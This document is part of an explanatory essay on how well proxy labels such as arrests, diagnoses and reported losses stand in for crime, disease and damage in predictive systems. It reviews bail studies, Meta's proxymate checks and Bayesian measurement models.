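A slightly lower p-value for race would have meant a pass, but it would not have shown whether arrests are a good measure of crime. Coston stresses this limit. The test compares recorded outcomes, and the analyst must decide which of them are permissible. The data also leave out defendants whom courts kept in jail, although courts use the scores to decide whom to release.

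### Checks that need some labelled cases

Analysts can check a proxy directly if someone has recorded the property, or something close to it, in a few cases. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends one such check for measures computed from text. Analysts first predict human-coded labels from features that shouldn't matter, such as a text's length, topic and place of publication. They then add the computed measure and see whether the predictions improve. If the predictions don't improve, the measure may be detecting only style or subject. The human-coded labels need checking too, because a measure can't agree closely with unreliable labels.

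Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a broader set of 46 checks that Meta uses and has released as free software. The checks compare a proxy with the outcome it stands for, in cases that have both. They fall into four levels:

| Level | What the analyst wants to know | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the cases with both measurements resemble the whole population? | Compare the average characteristics of the two groups |
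| Unit | Does the proxy match the outcome in individual cases? | Calculate the proxy's error rates |
| Estimate | Does the proxy give the same overall answer? | See whether its confidence interval contains the estimate from the real outcome |
| Domain | Does the relationship hold in other periods, places or experiments? | Predict one experiment's result from the others |

A proxy can pass at one level and fail at another. Errors in individual cases may cancel out in an average, for example, and a relationship that held in past experiments may not hold in the next. Meta's researchers report six applications:

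| Outcome of interest | Why a proxy was needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue after unpaid bills | Takes more than 60 days to observe | Accepted for the direction of effects |
| Mobile app performance | No experiments on ordinary users | Accepted after adjustment |
| Advertising conversions | Take 21 days, but decisions are due after 7 | Accepted |
| Type of user account | Human labels for few accounts | Accepted |
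| Scams on a messaging platform | Human labels for few accounts | All three proxies rejected |
| Quality of advertisements | Unavailable for individual users because of anonymisation | All proxies rejected |

In the first application, a model predicted unpaid bills immediately, so staff could judge experiments without waiting two months. The model was too imprecise for individual cases, but across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, its estimated effects explained 82 percent of the variation in the actual effects, and 23 of the 27 estimates were in the same direction as the actual effect. The team concluded that the proxy could show whether a change helped or harmed revenue, but not by how much.

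The scam case shows why the first level matters. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, mostly from a queue of suspicious content. In this sample, one of the three proxies agreed closely with the experts. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of account that the queue had underrepresented, they found that the proxies detected only 17 to 32 percent of scams. The estimated share of scam accounts also fell, from 31.9 percent to 3.0 percent.

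Prediction-powered inference would not have solved this on its own, because it relies on a representative sample. Applied to the queue without reweighting, it gave an estimate of 10.7 percent. The 3.0 percent estimate is also uncertain because it depends heavily on a few accounts with large weights. Rejecting the proxies led the team to work on a combination of several. In the advertising case, rejection stopped Meta from training a personalisation model on biased outcomes.

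The record comes from the company that built the software. Darmon and colleagues altered the figures to protect confidential data but kept their relative sizes. They also found that collecting the paired cases was often harder than running the checks, because the proxy and the outcome were in separate systems or nobody had recorded the proxy in time. The checks at the fourth level are unreliable when there are fewer than five past experiments or other settings to compare.

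Most of Meta's outcomes could be observed, though late or at high expense, so they are easier to check than medical need or crime. A company can find out who paid by waiting 60 days, but a court will never have a complete record of who reoffended. Even in the scam case, the checks used the experts' judgement as the truth, so they would not have revealed that a proxy missed a type of scam the experts routinely missed too.

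## When is an imperfect proxy good enough, and how can it be improved?

Whether a proxy is good enough depends partly on what would guide the decision without it. A court that gives up its risk tool still has to decide whom to release, and its judges don't have a complete record of offending either. They learn from the arrests and missed hearings they find out about, and they rely on signs such as a long criminal record.

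The evidence on judges is discouraging. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, estimated how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. When compared with recorded reoffending twenty years later, those estimates had a correlation of only about 0.2. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. Another study attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants to racial discrimination.

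Some of the judges' apparent errors in New Jersey may have been errors in the records, since undetected offences would have counted as successes. The judges' inconsistency is harder to attribute to the records, because it doesn't depend on how anyone measures reoffending.

### The bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether a machine learning model could improve on judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. This is difficult to test because nobody knows how the people judges jailed would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels.

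The researchers used the fact that cases reach judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss a hearing, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 14 miss one. The model then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If 6 of those ten are among the 18 who missed a hearing, 12 missed hearings remain among the 80 still released. The model has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people, and the comparison uses only recorded outcomes.

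This method can only test a model that detains more people than the lenient judge did. The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that also released some people whom judges had jailed, so the figures depend on estimates of how those people would have behaved. In that simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without changing the share of defendants jailed, or reduced that share by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

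"Crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. This label has an advantage over arrests because the court records missed hearings itself, so the count doesn't depend on where police patrol.

Judges may also have goals that the model leaves out, such as preventing violence or reducing racial inequality. A model could lower the number of missed hearings and still make things worse if it released more people who commit violent crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. The model could also achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. These checks make it less likely that the judges were pursuing other goals, though records of violent crime have the gaps that Fogliato and colleagues found. A judge might also have reasons that aren't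 recorded, such as a defendant's sick child.

The result came from simulating what would happen if courts followed the model, and it doesn't show that every judge predicts badly or that every tool predicts well. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because that figure is a minimum, it doesn't establish how the other judges perform. *Psychological AI* notes that the COMPAS tool uses more than 130 variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

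### The case against prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that the trouble goes beyond particular tools. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but PredPol doesn't, because it makes predictions about places.

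The researchers collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages. They chose eight that were widely used, had serious consequences and were documented well enough to study. Two of the eight were COMPAS and the Allegheny County child-welfare model. The others predicted job performance (HireVue), dropping out of college (EAB Navigate), loan default (Upstart), suicide (Facebook), medical risk (Optum's ImpactPro) and life insurance risk (Velogica). The researchers checked each system for seven flaws.

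| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who is likely to drop out may be planning to move to another city, so extra support would not help |
| The label differs from the property of interest | Re-arrest stands for crime |
| The training data differ from the people the system is used on | Some courts use a risk tool in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
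| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two features is nearly as accurate as COMPAS with 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If groups reoffend at different rates, calibrated scores can't also have equal false positive rates |
| People can't effectively contest decisions | Defendants can't correct the criminal history that COMPAS uses |
| People change their behaviour to suit the system | Borrowers open store credit cards to raise their credit scores |

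Because these flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building a model, Wang and colleagues expect them in new systems too and doubt that technical changes can remove them. The public accepts these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues argue that if the systems fail to deliver, the institutions using them are exceeding the power people have entrusted to them, so the systems should be considered illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. They list 27 questions for developers to answer before deployment.

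The researchers found some evidence of every flaw in every system. But in 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, including all seven for the life insurance product, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, drawn from a closely related system or from the researchers' own reasoning. They blame much of this on companies' secrecy, which is a good reason to demand more disclosure. Still, there is less direct evidence that the flaws are universal than the full table suggests.

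One earlier paper that Wang and colleagues criticize is by Kleinberg and others, who argued that many policy problems require only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and taking the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues report that they found no real policy problem of this kind. Bail comes closer than most, since a person in jail is very unlikely to miss a hearing. But predicting who will miss a hearing doesn't show whether it would be better for the court to help people attend, and a high bail amount may itself make reoffending more likely.

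### Replies to the case against

Two years earlier, Ludwig and Mullainathan had argued instead that algorithms in criminal justice fail because people build them badly, often by ignoring how far the recorded outcomes differ from what judges want. They also argued that a well-regulated algorithm is easier to examine and correct than a human mind. The health-care cost algorithm supports this view, since a new label removed most of the measured disparity faster than any hospital could have changed the habits of thousands of doctors. But researchers could make that repair because they had the scores, the labels and separate health records, and there is no comparable record of undetected crime to use as a new label.

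Another weakness of *Against Predictive Optimization* is that it compares systems with their developers' promises rather than with other ways of making the same decision. Judges can't see undetected crimes either, and they face the same limits on predicting what people will do. A system could fall short of its developers' promises and still be better than the alternatives. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. They also allow that a system may be legitimate if every available alternative would cause other serious harm.

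Their own suggestions include simple published rules and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. A lottery could work for college places but hardly for bail. Simple formulas can often match the accuracy of machine learning, and people can check them by hand, which makes decisions easier to contest. But a formula fitted to arrests has the same label bias as a neural network fitted to arrests.

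### Judging a system by its effects

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), proposes treating the introduction of a predictive system as a change of policy. An institution would then ask how the system changes its staff's decisions, and whether people end up better off than they would under an alternative, such as staff discretion or a set of priority categories. It would also consider the system's cost, because it could have spent the money on something else. The paper's 35 authors include Guerdan, Coston, Zanger-Tishler and all four researchers who had earlier written *Against Predictive Optimization*.

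Results by this standard are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for warning schools about likely dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect. In a large pilot, randomly chosen caseworkers received software that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. They largely ignored it, so even good recommendations could do little to help.

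Real-world changes can also be hard to attribute to a predictive tool. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 percent after the state replaced judges' discretion with an algorithmic risk assessment, but Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that wider reforms make the effect of such tools hard to isolate. Even the Georgia State trial tested a whole advising programme, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed.

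A trial can show whether a system helps even if nobody has worked out how its label relates to the property of interest, but the trial still needs a sound outcome measure. Graduation is a reasonable one for a university because it is close to what the university wants for its students. A court that counted re-arrests would be relying on the same doubtful proxy that the trial was supposed to test.

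### What each repair assumes

An institution with reason to keep a predictive system can try to narrow the gap between the label and the property it stands for. Most methods fall into four groups, and each depends on an assumption that the training data can't confirm.

| Repair | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a better label | Predict chronic conditions instead of cost | The new label has less harmful errors for this decision |
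| Record the property in a gold-standard sample | Survey 400 of 10,000 villages | The sample represents the population, and its own measurements are sound |
| Combine several proxies | Use labels from three language models | The proxies don't share the same errors |
| Build an explicit measurement model | Allow for undiagnosed disease | The assumed link between label and property is roughly right |

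Leaving out features or using a rubric can limit how much label bias a model learns, but neither changes the label.

A gold-standard sample is usually the most convincing way to improve a proxy, because it replaces an assumption with a measurement. But the sample may need to be large. Suppose a health agency wants to know how many uninsured people with diabetes are undiagnosed. If 14 percent of uninsured adults have diabetes, the agency would have to test about 1,430 of them to find 200 cases. If 29 percent of those 200 were undiagnosed, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points. The agency could then use the result to correct a model's predictions or, with prediction-powered inference, an average based on them.

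Combining proxies takes fewer resources, but it reduces only the errors that the proxies don't share. Suppose each proxy is the sum of medical need and an independent error with the same variance as need. One proxy then has a correlation of 0.71 with need, and the average of five has a correlation of 0.91. If every proxy also reflects access to care as strongly as it reflects need, these correlations fall to 0.58 and 0.67, and averaging more proxies can't raise the correlation above 0.71. As with diagnostic tests, checking whether the proxies agree isn't a reliable way to detect the error they share.

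### A measurement model for arrests

The remaining option is to model how the property produces the label, then use the label to estimate the property. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, by Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, does this for the simulated arrests that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used to show that adding a feature can do harm. In a Bayesian model, the analyst starts with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is, and updates it with the data. This model is hierarchical because one layer describes people's offending and another describes how offending leads to arrests.

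Let *X* be the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood. In simplified form, the layers are

offending = *βX* + individual differences

arrests = *αX* + *γ* × offending + chance

Here *β* is the relationship between neighbourhood policing and offending, *α* is the direct effect of policing on arrests, and *γ* is the effect of offending on arrests. Putting the first equation into the second gives

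arrests = (*α* + *βγ*)*X* + *γ* × individual differences + chance

The data determine the total *α* + *βγ*, but not *α* and *βγ* separately. Suppose the total is 0.48 and the analyst knows that *γ* is 0.4. A person lives in a neighbourhood where policing is one standard deviation above average, and their arrests are 0.48 standard deviations above average, exactly what the model predicts for that neighbourhood. The estimate of this person's offending depends entirely on the analyst's assumed value of *β*.

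| Assumed *β* | Implied *α* | Estimated offending, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

All three rows fit the arrest records equally well. More data would make the total more precise but would never choose between the rows.

In the simulation, the measurement model predicted offending more accurately than ordinary models trained on arrests, whether or not those models included the neighbourhood. It did so for every value of *β* the researchers tried, and was nearly as accurate as a model trained on offending itself. Its errors were unrelated to policing, while the errors of both ordinary models varied systematically by neighbourhood.

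But the researchers centred their priors for *β* and *γ* on the true values, which they knew because they had created the data. When they used wrong values, accuracy fell, and a wrong *β* brought back the systematic errors. They accept that nobody can check these values for real crime. For a court, the model is therefore more useful as a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary *β* over a plausible range and see whose risk scores change. An ordinary model trained on arrests also depends on this relationship, but its users don't have to state their assumptions about it.

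### A measurement model for diabetes

Health data can supply the missing knowledge. Mikhaeil and colleagues also built a model to find people who should have a blood test for diabetes, using whether a person reported a diagnosis as the label. Earlier research estimated that 16 percent of Americans with diabetes and health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 29 percent of those without insurance. Mikhaeil and colleagues used a national survey that had also measured blood sugar, so they could test the predictions against the disease itself.

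Their model gives each person an unobserved severity level. A person has diabetes if the level is above zero, but is diagnosed only if the level passes a higher threshold. This diagnosis threshold is higher for people without insurance than for people with it. The researchers set the two diagnosis thresholds to match the published rates. If 14.2 percent of people in each group have diabetes, the thresholds imply that about 11.8 percent of insured people and 10.2 percent of uninsured people have a diagnosis.

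The table compares this model with two ordinary ones trained on diagnoses and one trained on the blood-sugar results. Lower log loss is better.

| Model | Log loss | Accuracy | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, without insurance status | 0.333 | 85.8% | 57.4% |
| Diagnoses, with insurance status | 0.333 | 85.8% | 57.3% |
| Measurement model | 0.324 | 86.2% | 58.5% |
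| Trained on actual disease | 0.324 | 86.1% | 58.9% |

The improvement is clearer in the predicted risks than in accuracy, where the differences look small. Accuracy isn't very informative here because about 86 percent of people don't have diabetes. Both models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and adding insurance status made this worse for uninsured people, who would then have been less likely to get a test. Dropping insurance status, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues would suggest, avoided the extra harm but left everyone's predicted risk too low. The measurement model was well calibrated for both insured and uninsured people.

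A rough version of the correction needs only the formula for false negatives. If an uninsured person's predicted chance of being diagnosed with diabetes is 10 percent, and doctors miss 29 percent of cases among uninsured people, the person's chance of having diabetes is about 0.10/0.71, or 14 percent. For an insured person with the same prediction, it is about 12 percent.

The test was favourable because the published rates covered almost the same years and population as the survey. An agency that used those rates for another country could make its predictions worse. The model also requires data on who is uninsured. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that if the groups were racial, using membership as an input might break laws against treating people differently by race.

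### Calibrating a label with cleaner proxies

When the label's error rates are unknown, another measurement may help if it is independent of whatever causes the label's errors. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to disaster losses in American counties. Reported losses depend on both the damage and the county's ability to survey it. Satellite images show how much built-up land turned to water in a flood, regardless of what local officials reported.

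The method uses *variational autoencoders*, neural networks that learn to summarise data in a few numbers. It has three steps:

1. One network summarises the satellite measures for each county, without receiving the reported loss. The summary is meant to describe the physical damage.
2. A second network receives the summary, the reported loss and facts about the county such as its income and population. It gives the county a score for reporting bias.
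3. The researchers match each county that has a high bias score with low-scoring counties that suffered similar damage. The average difference in reported losses is the estimated bias.

The method assumes that the bias doesn't affect the satellite measures and that the summary captures everything relevant about the true loss. The second assumption is hard to meet. If a flood covers the same area in two counties but the homes in one are worth twice as much, the true loss is greater there, and the method could wrongly count the difference as a reporting error. In its basic form, the method also assumes that bias either is absent or adds the same amount everywhere.

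The researchers tested it on data from two randomised trials, one of job training and one of public health insurance. They added a known bias, measured in standard deviations, to the outcomes and tried to recover it with four versions of the model. The table gives the range of the average estimates.

| True bias | Estimate, job-training data | Estimate, health-insurance data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
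| 5 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| 10 | 6.5 to 7.6 | 7.5 to 7.8 |

The paper describes the health-insurance results as accurate, but the method overestimated the smallest bias by at least half and underestimated the largest by about a quarter. Even a bias of one standard deviation is large, so the first row is probably the most relevant to practice. For a bias of 10 in the job-training data, a simpler method that used only people's background characteristics came closer, with an estimate of 12.0.

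There is no way to check the answer using the real disaster data. Vishnubhatla and colleagues write that floods had the most reporting bias, but the caption of their chart puts wildfires first. They also ignored the sign of each county's difference, so chance differences between counties would look like bias even if every county reported its losses correctly. For now, the method is better for suggesting where reports need checking than for correcting them.

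### When a proxy is defensible

No repair makes a proxy sound for every purpose, so an institution has to defend it for a particular decision. Evidence of five kinds would support that defence:

- The proxy tracks the property among the people the decision concerns. Satellite estimates of spending did this poorly near the poverty line, so they are a weak basis for choosing between two poor villages.
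- Its errors are small, or someone has measured how they differ between groups. Blood tests provided such figures for undiagnosed diabetes.
- Another outcome, with different sources of error, supports the same conclusion. Laboratory results did this for chronic conditions as a measure of health.
- The relationship between proxy and property survives the decision itself, as it did not when doctors suppressed extra heartbeats in CAST.
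- Decisions made with the proxy turn out better than the realistic alternative, judged by something other than the label. The Georgia State trial measured graduation in this way.

How much of this evidence to demand depends on the stakes. Wang and colleagues see little harm in a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends them advertisements. They would ask much more of a system that imposes a burden, such as jail, on people who can't go elsewhere.

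The same prediction can therefore be acceptable for one use and not for another. A court could reasonably use predicted missed hearings to decide who gets a reminder by text message. The court records missed hearings directly, a wrong prediction means one unnecessary message, and it could send some reminders at random to find out whether they work. To jail people based on the same score, the court would need evidence like that of the bail study, preferably confirmed by an experiment in its own courtrooms. If the score predicted re-arrest instead, the court would also need to know how often offences go undetected in each neighbourhood, which no court knows.
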